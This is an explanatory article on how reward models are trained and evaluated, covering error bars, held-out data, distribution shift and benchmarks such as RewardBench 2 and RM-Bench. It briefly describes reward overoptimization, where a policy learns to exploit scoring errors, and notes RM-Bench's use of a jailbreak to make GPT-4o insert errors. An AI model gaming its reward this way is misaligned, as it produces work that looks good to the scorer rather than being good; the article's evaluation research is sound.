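# Testing Reward Models on Held-Out Data, and Keeping Public Benchmarks Valid When They Are Reused

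## Reward models and how a test set scores them

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response, and returns a score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use reward models where no program can check an answer, for example whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether a summary leaves out the important part. People could judge these things, but training a language model takes far more judgements than they can supply, so developers use the reward model's scores instead. To compare reward models, researchers publish test sets, or benchmarks, of responses whose ranking is already known, and measure how often each model ranks them correctly.

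Researchers were scoring generated text before they called the scorers reward models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces the practice to translation and summarisation systems of the mid-2010s, which researchers trained on scores that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. Some of those systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Later scores compared meaning instead of shared words, which reduced the problem. Separately, researchers working on games and robotics introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. A 2018 essay proposed a dedicated model of human preferences, and in 2020 researchers applied the approach to summarisation. The first benchmark for such models, RewardBench, did not appear until 2024.

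### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected. In the standard construction, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a developer takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. The model processes each response with the prompt, producing a score c for the chosen response and r for the rejected one.

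The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks an item with probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the formula becomes:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − r))

The training loss for the pair is −ln P, which falls as the model gives the human's choice a higher probability.

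Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is Canberra and the rejected one is Sydney. A half-trained model scores them 1.8 and 0.6. The difference is 1.2, e^−1.2 is about 0.30, and P is 1/1.30, or 0.77. The loss is 0.26. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. In each training step, the gradient that raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one is proportional to 1 − P, so it is more than three times as large for the wrongly ordered pair as for the correctly ordered one.

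The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would have given the same probability and the same loss, so a reward of 1.8 means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with a 1.8 from another reward model. The loss also never compares responses to different prompts. A test can therefore fairly examine only how the model orders several responses to the same prompt.

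A second family of scorers generates text. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses, with no scoring layer added. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt of this type from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and several other qualities, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict for one response or a tie. It also warns against favouring the response shown first or the longer one, which suggests that judges are prone to these biases. Generative reward models work in much the same way, and some developers train them specifically for judging. Lambert writes that generative scorers tend to trail ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks. That may be too sweeping, because three of the top five places on the 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, went to models that the benchmark's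 makers class as judges.

### What the scores are for

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler of the two main uses. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's worked examples, four responses to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first goes out and the other three go in the bin. The language model itself stays as it was. (If the developer instead collects the winners and trains the language model on them, the procedure is rejection sampling.)

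Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does change the language model, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy generates a response to a training prompt, and the reward model scores it. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats over thousands of batches or more. Training usually also subtracts a penalty from the reward, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift further from those of a frozen copy of the original policy.

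In best-of-N sampling, a scoring mistake does harm only when it lifts a poor response above all the others in the batch. RLHF moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, so if the reward model overrates a kind of response that the policy can produce, training makes the policy produce it more often. This failure is called reward overoptimization.

### Accuracy and the number of rejected responses

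Most reward-model benchmarks report accuracy, the share of test items on which the model scores the chosen response above every rejected one. A margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. With one chosen and one rejected response, random scoring would give 50% accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one chosen response and three rejected ones in most of its test, which lowers chance accuracy to 25% and leaves more room for good models to score above chance.

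The stricter four-response format lowers scores even when the material is no harder. Suppose a reward model wins 90% of its comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response. If it wins each of the three comparisons in a four-response item independently with that probability, it gets the whole item right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is 17 points lower with no change in skill. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs, but we can't tell from those two scores alone how much of the drop comes from harder prompts and how much from the harder format.

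Independence is a simplifying assumption, though, and its failure is easiest to see at chance level. A random scorer wins each comparison half the time, so it would get 12.5% of the items right (one half cubed) if the comparisons were independent. It actually gets 25% right, because all three comparisons use the same score for the chosen response. When that score is high, the response tends to win all three, and when it is low, the response tends to lose several at once, which concentrates the losses in fewer items.

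If a model wins 90% of comparisons against each of three rejected responses, its four-way accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if no two losses fall on the same item, and 90% if the model always loses either all three comparisons or none. Independent losses would give 73%. If the scores of good and rejected responses are normally distributed with equal spread, accuracy is about 78%. Uneven difficulty also raises it, since a confusing prompt is likely to spoil all three comparisons. Losses could instead spread across more items if each rejected response contained a different trap, but 73% is probably on the low side for most real models.

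The conversion is also useful in the other direction. An accuracy of 40% is well above chance when there are three rejected responses, although it would be below chance on pairs. It corresponds to winning about 74% of the single comparisons if they are independent, and somewhat fewer if the errors cluster.

### How far luck moves a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test set as a random sample from a much larger imagined population of similar questions, and estimates how far the measured accuracy may be from the accuracy over that whole population. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

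One part of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model recognizes that a response has followed an exact instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. It has 160 items, and many models score near 40%. The standard error for a score of 40% is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6/160, or 3.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 7.6 points. A measured 40% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 32% and 48%. Of the 21 models on the main leaderboard, 13 score within that range. The leader in this part scores 66.3%, well above them. The order of the 13 is much less certain, because a gap of 2.5 points between two of them is only four items.

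The 160 items contain 480 comparisons of a chosen with a rejected response, but these are not 480 independent pieces of evidence, because each prompt supplies three of them. For related questions, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation within each group. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

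When two models are compared on the same items, the difference between their scores needs its own margin. If the two scores were independent, that margin would be about 10.7 points at this accuracy and test size. It is usually smaller because both models tend to get many of the same items right or wrong, and this shared variation cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the margin drops back to 7.6 points. As Miller notes, this reduction in noise is free, but it requires item-level results, which a table of averages does not contain.

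The 1.96 rule is less reliable on small tests because it rests on the central limit theorem, which gives a bell-shaped error only when the sample is large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. The rule also fails at the extremes, giving a margin of zero to a model that gets 20 out of 20. The paper recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works properly near 0% and 100%. For 64 right out of 160, the Wilson interval is 32.7% to 47.7%, hardly different from the simple rule's. The choice matters more for safety or chat subsets where the best models score 97% or 98%.

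Some reward-model papers report margins of error. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users, reports Wilson intervals of about ±3 points, based on 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain. The paper concludes that its rankings are statistically robust, which is reasonable for wide gaps but too strong for gaps of a point or two. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

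Ranking also tends to inflate the top score, because the model that comes first is likely to have had some luck. If 13 reward models all had a true accuracy of 40% on such a 160-item test, the expected top score would be between 46% and 47% with independent errors, and nearly 45% with errors correlated at 0.5. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this winner's curse on leaderboards for general language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was inflated by 0.9 points, and they could not tell the top 13 of 173 models apart. New records on that leaderboard in 2025 typically improved on the previous one by 0.8 points. The study did not cover reward models, but the same bias affects any list sorted by a noisy score, and keeping the test private does not prevent it.

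### Precision, validity and an untouched test set

A score is precise if it would change little on a newly drawn set of items of the same kind. The formulas above describe this precision, and using more items improves it.

Even a test set of ten thousand items can't show whether a reward model scores the intended quality if the labels reflect the wrong one. For example, if annotators favoured long answers, a reward model can reach high accuracy by favouring them too. Gehrmann goes further and doubts that a general-purpose benchmark can show much about which reward model is better, because much of what a reward model should score depends on who deploys it and under what policies, such as which requests the language model ought to refuse.

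A reward model's reported accuracy can also exceed its accuracy on new items if the test set influenced its training or selection. The model may have been trained on the test items or close copies of them, or its developers may have tried many versions and kept the one that scored highest on the public test. The margin of error does not widen to reflect either problem, because it is computed from the same items.

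## What it means for a test set to be held out

A reported accuracy is hard to interpret unless the developer states what the test set was held out from. At a minimum, the test items must not have been used to train the reward model or to choose which version to report. Test questions can meet this requirement and still closely resemble the training questions, in which case the accuracy may be a poor guide to how the model will do on other kinds of questions.

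Suppose a company has 50,000 preference pairs for training a reward model. Its cooking assistant wrote all the responses, and its staff labelled the more helpful one in each pair. The held-out test closest to the training data is a random split, in which the company sets aside 2,000 of the pairs before training. (If several pairs share a prompt, a careless split puts the same prompt in both the training and test sets.) A slightly more distant test uses new cooking questions from the same users, and a still more distant one uses questions from a new domain, such as tax. The company could also have other companies' language models write the responses, or change the standard of judgement, for example by asking dietitians to label the safer recipe rather than the more helpful one.

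Apart from the random split, each of these is a distribution shift, meaning that the training and test data differ in their prompts, response writers or standard of judgement. Their order by distance from the training data is only rough, because a developer can combine the changes freely. Published benchmarks usually combine several, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a drop in accuracy.

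Some tests change only the surface of the text. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench in 2025 by adding alterations such as typos and paraphrases to prompts from RewardBench. If an alteration leaves the better response the same but a reward model's ranking changes, the model must have been relying on the wording. Malik and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. A bad result on such a test is more informative than a good one, because the original prompts are public and a reward model that does well may have been tuned on them.

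### A new domain

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger shift, to legal tasks. It collects 1,331 preference pairs on tasks that range from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 language models wrote the responses. Legal annotators wrote marking schemes, an automatic scorer applied them, and a person then checked each pair. The team kept only the pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic label.

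General language models prompted as judges took the top 14 places, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with 86.9% accuracy. The best specialised reward model reached 78.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that specialised reward models transfer less reliably to law than strong general models do. However, most of the leading judges are far larger than the reward models, so this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of size. At equal size, the reward models scored higher. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, scored 75.7% as a prompted judge, while a Skywork reward model built on it scored 78.1%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 67.4% and 70.9%. The Qwen gap is close to the margin of error, but neither gap suggests that training on general preferences made the models worse at judging legal answers.

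The ranking of reward models did change a good deal. Six models appear both on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard of Malik and colleagues and in the legal results:

| Model | RewardBench 2 average (%) | LegalRewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge | 77.7 | 78.5 |
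| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 68.9 |

The two columns are not on the same scale, because RewardBench 2 mostly uses four responses per prompt and the legal test uses two. The rankings can still be compared, and the leader on RewardBench 2 ranks fifth of the six models on the legal test. The three models built on Llama are more than 11 points apart on RewardBench 2 but within 3 points of each other on the legal test. Language may explain much of this, since the legal material is in Chinese and Alibaba's Qwen models were probably trained on more Chinese text. A lead on RewardBench 2 therefore does not always carry over to Chinese law, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the legal content from that of the language.

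The judges seem to struggle partly because they lack knowledge. When Huang and colleagues gave them a reference answer with the two responses, all five judges they tested improved. Qwen3-14B went from 77.8% to 86.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8%. But the annotators had used the same reference answers to write their marking schemes, so a reference also gives the judge some information about the standard used for the labels.

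Training on legal data did not reliably solve the problem. The team collected legal questions, removed those that closely resembled the benchmark, and trained reward models on about 39,000 preference pairs made from the rest. A conventional reward model built on Qwen3-8B reached 73.0%, below both the 75.7% that the untrained model reached with a prompt and the 78.1% of the Skywork model, which was not trained specifically on law. A generative reward model trained on the same pairs reached 79.0%. With an older and weaker base model, Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of training raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. A reward model trained outside a domain can therefore beat one trained inside it, so the distance between training and test data is a poor guide to accuracy unless the training data is of comparable quality.

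### Responses from other models

A reward model may also treat responses differently depending on which language model wrote them. Malik and colleagues tested for this on 977 prompts, each with responses from eight language models. Raw scores from different reward models can't be compared, so they used each reward model's scores to rank the eight responses to each prompt, then averaged the ranks each language model received.

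Reward models built on Tulu, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did. Those built on Llama and Qwen also favoured responses from their own families. The eight sources of the responses surely differed in quality, but this does not invalidate the comparison, because every reward model ranked the same responses. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference pairs, some of which contain Tulu's own responses, also ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on a different set of pairs did. When the reward models were separated by training data, they still favoured responses from their base model's family.

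Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant. The experiment had no labels for the better response, so it can't show how often the preference leads to a wrong choice. But it shows that a test set can be closer to some reward models than to others, even if none of them was trained on its items. If Qwen had written all the chosen responses in a test and other models all the rejected ones, reward models built on Qwen would start with an advantage. They would start with a disadvantage if the writers were swapped. Using many response writers on both sides, as RewardBench 2 does in most of its subsets, makes a large advantage of this kind less likely.

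### A new standard of judgement

Computer-use agents are language models that operate websites, phones and desktop programs by clicking, typing and running commands. A reward model for such an agent reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent completed the task. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two open reward models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, on nearly 100,000 examples. Several strong models, rather than people, labelled each run, and the team kept only the runs on which these models were nearly unanimous.

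The team then tested the models on three benchmarks from earlier work: OSWorld for desktops, AndroidWorld for phones and WebArena for websites. OS-Shepherd's training data included none of their tasks or runs. The labels also came from a new source, the human-written programs that each benchmark uses to check whether the agent completed its task. The general domain was the same, since the training data also covered desktops, phones and the web.

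Before this training, the smaller model's base, Qwen3.5-9B, was far too lenient. On 1,019 runs that people had labelled for the team's own benchmark, it accepted 98.9% of the successful runs but caught only 59.9% of the failed ones. After training, it accepted 86.6% of the successful runs and caught 86.0% of the failed ones. On all three earlier benchmarks, the trained models were more accurate than every general open model in the comparison, including one about 44 times the size of OS-Shepherd-9B. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, OS-Shepherd-9B also caught far more failures than any general Qwen judge.

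Sun and colleagues note, however, that balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successful runs and the accuracy on failed runs, stayed roughly flat on the earlier benchmarks. A stricter threshold for calling a run successful accounted for most of what transferred.

Accuracy depends on the share of test runs that succeeded. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of successful runs and catches 50% of failed ones, while a stricter judge accepts 80% and catches 65%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 72.5%. If 30% of the test runs are successful, the lenient judge gets 63.5% right and the stricter one 69.5%. If 70% are successful, the lenient judge does better, with 81.5% against 75.5%. A change in the mix of outcomes can therefore look like better or worse generalisation even though neither judge has changed.

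A new standard also has its own errors. Sun and colleagues held that a judge could replace the checking programs if it agreed with them about 90% of the time. The best judges came close to that level on phones, fell about 6 points short on websites and did considerably worse on desktops. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the judges' mistakes, though some may come from the programs'. On OSWorld, 88% of eight judges' errors were runs that the judge accepted and the program failed. Agreement also fell from 76% to 57% once runs went past 16 steps, and the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which often can't confirm that an agent finished a long task.

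### Prompts that will also test the policy

The prompts in a reward-model test should also be independent of the benchmarks that will later measure the policy. Suppose a developer compares reward models on questions from MATH, a public set of competition problems, and picks the most accurate one. The developer then uses it to choose among the policy's answers and reports the policy's score on MATH. That score will tend to overstate how well the same procedure works on other mathematics, because the developer picked the reward model for its performance on those questions. Shared questions can also make reward-model accuracy and policy performance appear more closely related.

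This can happen even if the reward model never trained on MATH, so the usual check for test items in the training data would miss it. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts of RewardBench 2 with twenty widely used language model benchmarks and ensured no overlap. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Most of the rest are in the safety subset, which draws on an existing collection called CoCoNot.

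Two test sets can share no prompts and still test the same task. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 takes its constraints from the categories of another benchmark, IFBench. A developer who chose a reward model for its score on this part and then tested the policy trained with it on IFBench would be using different prompts but the same kinds of constraint. That is acceptable if the developer's claim is about those kinds of constraint, but a problem if it is about following instructions in general.

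### New items from a familiar benchmark

Much can depend on what a test set was held out from, as *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) shows. In it, Yue, Wu and colleagues improve LLM judges by giving them a page of written guidance, without changing their weights. For each of five RewardBench 2 subsets, they drew 100 items at random, had a language model write candidate guidance from the judge's answers to them, and kept the version that scored highest on those 100 items. They then tested the judge on the rest of the subset.

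With this guidance, the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 57.0% to 70.5%. The test items were held out in the ordinary sense, because they were not used to write or select the guidance. But they shared the benchmark's domains, response writers and labelling rules with the items that were used. In the safety subset, for example, the chosen response declines the request and the three rejected ones comply. A judge could learn that rule from 100 items and apply it to the other 350 without becoming any better at deciding when a refusal is appropriate. Qwen3-8B also gained most on safety, from 69.6% to 93.3%, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

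In a more distant test from the same study, Yue and colleagues used guidance from one subset on another. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the factuality subset was 52.2% without guidance and 64.3% with guidance from factuality items. Guidance from the Focus subset, which tests whether a response stays on topic, lowered accuracy to about 41%, 23 points below the result with factuality guidance. Transfer worked much better in mathematics, where guidance from the reasoning part of the original RewardBench raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 mathematics subset from 59.0% to 71.5%, as much as guidance from that subset itself did.

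The random split supports the claim that 100 examples help a judge evaluate more examples of the same kind, which is useful to a company that can label 100 of its own cases. But placing the 70.5% on a leaderboard beside models that never used any RewardBench 2 items would be misleading. The average also leaves out the benchmark's sixth subset, and the instruction-following part retains only 60 test items, which gives its score a margin of error of about 12 points.

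### When the base model's training data are unknown

Most reward models start from an existing language model, whose developer may not have disclosed its training data. A reward-model developer can search the preference pairs for strings of words from the test set, but often can't search the base model's training data. The accurate description in that case is that the test set was held out from the reward-model training, and that its overlap with the base model's training data is unknown. The developer doesn't know enough to call the test set "unseen" without qualification.

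Release dates can sometimes rule out training on a benchmark. Qwen3-8B came out shortly before RewardBench 2 (June 2025), so it can't have trained on the published benchmark, although its training data could have included similar questions from elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another judge in the study by Yue and colleagues, came out in 2026, so it could have trained on the benchmark. Qwen3.5, the base of both OS-Shepherd models, could also have trained on the three earlier benchmarks in the OS-Shepherd study, which predate it.

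Comparing a reward model with its untuned base removes part of this uncertainty, because both have had the same exposure to the test material. On WebArena, the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, was so lenient that it scored below a judge that always answers "failure". The tuned model, OS-Shepherd-9B, did not. Prior exposure can't easily explain that difference, but it could have raised both scores, so the comparison is better evidence for the gain from training than for the final accuracy.

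### What "general-purpose" adds

A developer who calls a reward model general-purpose claims that it will work in domains nobody singled out when building it. An average score over several domains is weak evidence for this, partly because the training data may have covered all of them. In that case, every test is fairly close to the training data.

Averages can also hide large differences between domains. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Tulu base on two public collections of preference pairs. On RewardBench 2, the best model trained on the Tulu collection averaged 63.5%, and the best trained on the Skywork collection averaged 66.7%. The Tulu-trained model scored higher on factuality (74.3% to 62.9%), while the Skywork-trained model scored higher on the Focus subset (93.7% to 71.3%). Someone who needed a reward model to catch factual errors and chose by the average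 would have picked the one that scored lower on factuality.

A more direct test would remove one domain from training, train the reward model on the others, and measure its accuracy on the missing one. Repeating this for each domain would show how far accuracy falls on subjects the training data don't cover, and the worst result would matter more than the average. The results would still apply only to domains about as unfamiliar as those tested, and Chinese law could be harder than any of them.

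Because the right score depends on who deploys the model, as Gehrmann points out, a reward model's accuracy also has a limit that testing cannot remove. Suppose one company wants its assistant to answer a medical question and another wants it to refuse. A reward model that receives only the question and the responses must rank the responses the same way for both companies. It will be right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy across the two is 50% on every such pair of responses, however good its training data. To serve both, a general-purpose reward model would need each company's standard as part of its input, and its developer would have to test it on standards that were absent from its training.

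## Benchmarks with a known right answer

Several benchmarks use items in which one response is worse because of an error that someone can check, such as a bug in the code, a wrong final answer or a false date. They do this because companies can reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should answer a medical question, but are unlikely to disagree about whether a program crashes.

A checkable answer also raises the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, point out that accuracy on older collections of human preferences reaches at most 60% to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with each other. When one response is verifiably better, any score below 100% comes from mistakes by the model or errors in the labels.

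### RewardBench

That 2024 paper introduced RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four sections. The Chat section (358 pairs) mostly pairs a strong response with a much weaker one, such as one from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. In most of Chat Hard (456), the rejected response looks polished but answers a slightly different question. Safety (740) includes requests a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct math solutions with incorrect ones, and working code with buggy code in six programming languages.

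Most of the prompts came from existing public tests, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which developers also use to test policies. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and language models wrote the incorrect ones, so a reward model could do well by telling human from machine writing rather than by judging correctness. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that the benchmark favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

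Scores on RewardBench rose quickly. Starling-RM-34B ranked first in Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench*. By June 2024 it was fifth with 81.4%, and a smaller model, ArmoRM, led with 89.0%. Both scored 96.9% on Chat, which left little room for improvement. The largest gain was on Chat Hard, where Starling scored 57.2% and ArmoRM 76.8%. A Skywork model later took first place, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* describes scores as close to saturation. Some of the rise may come from tuning models to a public test. The gaps between the best models are now so small that luck and labelling errors could account for much of their order.

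### RM-Bench: substance crossed with style

When a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak one writes the rejected response, a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed most of that clue by having GPT-4o write both responses, except for harmful answers to dangerous requests, which came from an uncensored version of Llama. For chat questions, they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. Annotators then checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used reference answers and unit tests to select one right and one wrong.

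Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons for each of 1,327 prompts. A reward model's normal accuracy is the share it gets right when the two styles match, which happens in three of the nine comparisons. Easy accuracy is its share on the three where the correct response has the richer style, and hard accuracy is its share on the three where the incorrect response does.

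In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a short, correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the score by only 0.01. With an added clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, the false statement scored 4.66. The reward model therefore ranked the correct statement above a false one of the same length but below a longer false one.

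The best model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89.0% when the correct response had the richer style (easy accuracy), 74.7% when the styles matched (normal accuracy) and 46.6% when the incorrect response had the richer style (hard accuracy). The odds that it picked the correct response were therefore about 8 to 1, 3 to 1 and 0.9 to 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models are closer to models of style preference. These figures suggest a slightly milder conclusion, because style shifted the odds by a factor of about three in either direction, roughly as much as correctness did.

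The same model did worse in technical subjects, with a hard accuracy of 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The detailed code answers were only about 25% longer than the concise ones, whereas in chat they were nearly nine times as long. The model seems to have been so poor at identifying correct code that even a modest difference in style determined which answer it scored higher. Style bias can also favor plainer answers, as it apparently did in SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model whose probabilities the team converted into rewards. Its hard accuracy was 69.4% and its easy accuracy only 57.5%, so hard accuracy alone would overstate how good it is.

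Scores have risen since. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 79.2% and a hard accuracy of 70.7% for its own 32-billion-parameter model. A September 2026 comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 82.6% on average.

### PPE and JudgeBench

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that errors a model was asked to make may not resemble the errors a policy makes in training. They built the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to address this, while the other half uses human votes. They took questions from five public benchmarks that have automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. Four language models answered the questions. The resulting dataset has 2,555 prompts, each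 with 32 responses from a single model, and each benchmark's own checker marks every response right or wrong.

The team dropped prompts on which all 32 responses were right or all were wrong, since the choice of response would make no difference. It also dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right, partly to exclude lucky guesses, where nonsense reasoning happens to end in the correct answer. The filter can't remove all of them, because guessing on a question with four options is right 25% of the time.

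With 32 responses per prompt, a researcher can simulate best-of-N sampling for every N up to 32. A larger N makes a correct response more likely to be available, but also makes the reward model more likely to overrate a wrong one. On the coding problems, many reward models' selections got worse as N grew. Frick and colleagues also drew five pairs of right and wrong responses for each prompt, so that the benchmark could also test LLM judges, which can't easily compare 32 responses.

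On these pairs, the best reward model of 2024, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69%, and Claude 3.5, used as a judge, averaged 68%. None of the models listed scored above 63% on the graduate science questions. A baseline that judged only by length averaged 46% overall and 31% on code, where the longer answer was usually wrong. In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 75.1% on the correctness set.

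JudgeBench also tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a hard problem in mathematics, coding or reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that GPT-4o and the top reward models score only about 64%, but Wang and colleagues' table gives the Skywork model 73.4% and GPT-4o 59.8%. The prompt and the test procedure affect the score, which may explain why the two reports differ by about four points on GPT-4o.

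### How RewardBench 2 was built

RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE mostly reuse public prompts, which often come with reference answers or working checks. Most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased user questions from WildChat, a project that collects conversations with users' consent. These questions usually have no answer key. Malik and colleagues checked them for overlap with policy benchmarks and sorted them by quality and topic, using classifiers and their own reading. They kept about 3,000 candidates across all domains before making the final selection. The RewardBench 2 paper appeared at ICLR 2026, which lists the benchmark as *RewardEval*.

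The six subsets differ in what makes a response wrong and in who judged it wrong. The last column gives each subset's highest score in the conference version's table of leading models.

| Subset | Prompts | What separates chosen from rejected | How the team set and checked the labels | Highest score (%) |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two LLM judges had to agree; people made spot checks | 87.2 |
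| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Breaking an exact instruction | Programs, then people | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote of models; people checked every item | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying when the model should decline | An LLM judge with written rules; people checked every item | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a different question | Labels follow from the method; people checked the method | 98.4 |
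| Ties | 102 | Being outside a set of valid answers | People | 90.6 |

### Scoring a question with several right answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model should put all seven above anything wrong, and it should not care much which of the seven it gets. The Ties subset tests both. Suppose two reward models score four of the possible answers as follows:

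| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Red | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Green | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Violet | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both models score every right answer above the wrong one, so both pass the accuracy test. To pass the second test, a model's margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than its spread among the right ones. Model A passes because its margin between violet and brown is 1.6 and its spread from red to violet is only 0.4. Model B has a margin of 0.4 and a spread of 1.6, so it fails. The subset score is a weighted combination of the two tests, so model B gets only part of the credit.

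The second test matters because RLHF trains the policy to raise these scores. Under Model B, the policy gains 0.4 by replacing brown with violet and 1.6 by replacing violet with red, so training would push it harder towards always answering "red" than towards answering correctly. The test also suits scores that have no fixed scale, since adding a constant to all four or multiplying them by ten doesn't change the result.

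A judge that only names the best response produces no margins for scoring the Ties subset, and papers handle this differently. Yue and colleagues left Ties out of their average. *VERA* (2026) reports a Ties score based on selection alone, and warns that neither this score nor an average that includes it is comparable with the published ones. Before comparing two RewardBench 2 averages, a reader needs to check how many subsets each includes and how the researchers scored Ties.

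### Leading scores on RewardBench 2

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the conference version, 84.1%. It leads on Precise Instruction Following and Focus, while four other models lead the remaining subsets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores highest in mathematics with 89.8%, 12 points above the Skywork model, but lowest of the 21 listed models on Focus with 80.5%. The average gives each subset equal weight whatever its size, so one Ties prompt affects it about five times as much as one Focus prompt.

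The conference version mixes figures from different dates. In its introduction, the leading models score below 40% on Precise Instruction Following and below 70% on Math, probably because those figures cover only models available around the benchmark's release in June 2025. The results table includes later models, and its top scores on the same subsets are 66.3% and 89.8%.

Later comparisons do not show which model leads now. In the one Wang and colleagues published on 30 September 2026, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks first with 78.2%, close to the 78.4% in the conference table, but that comparison leaves out the Llama version that scored 84.1%. Neither table includes the strongest general language models of 2026. On Math in particular, where the questions range from middle school to college level, a current model would probably beat the 2025 record.

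The procedure also inflates judges' scores slightly, because Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge and reported the better of two noisy results. One prompt asked the judge to pick the best of four responses, and the other asked it to rate each response from 1 to 10. The team tried both because nobody has settled the best way to prompt a judge. Ratings also produced many ties, for which a judge received partial credit, such as half a point if two responses shared the top rating.

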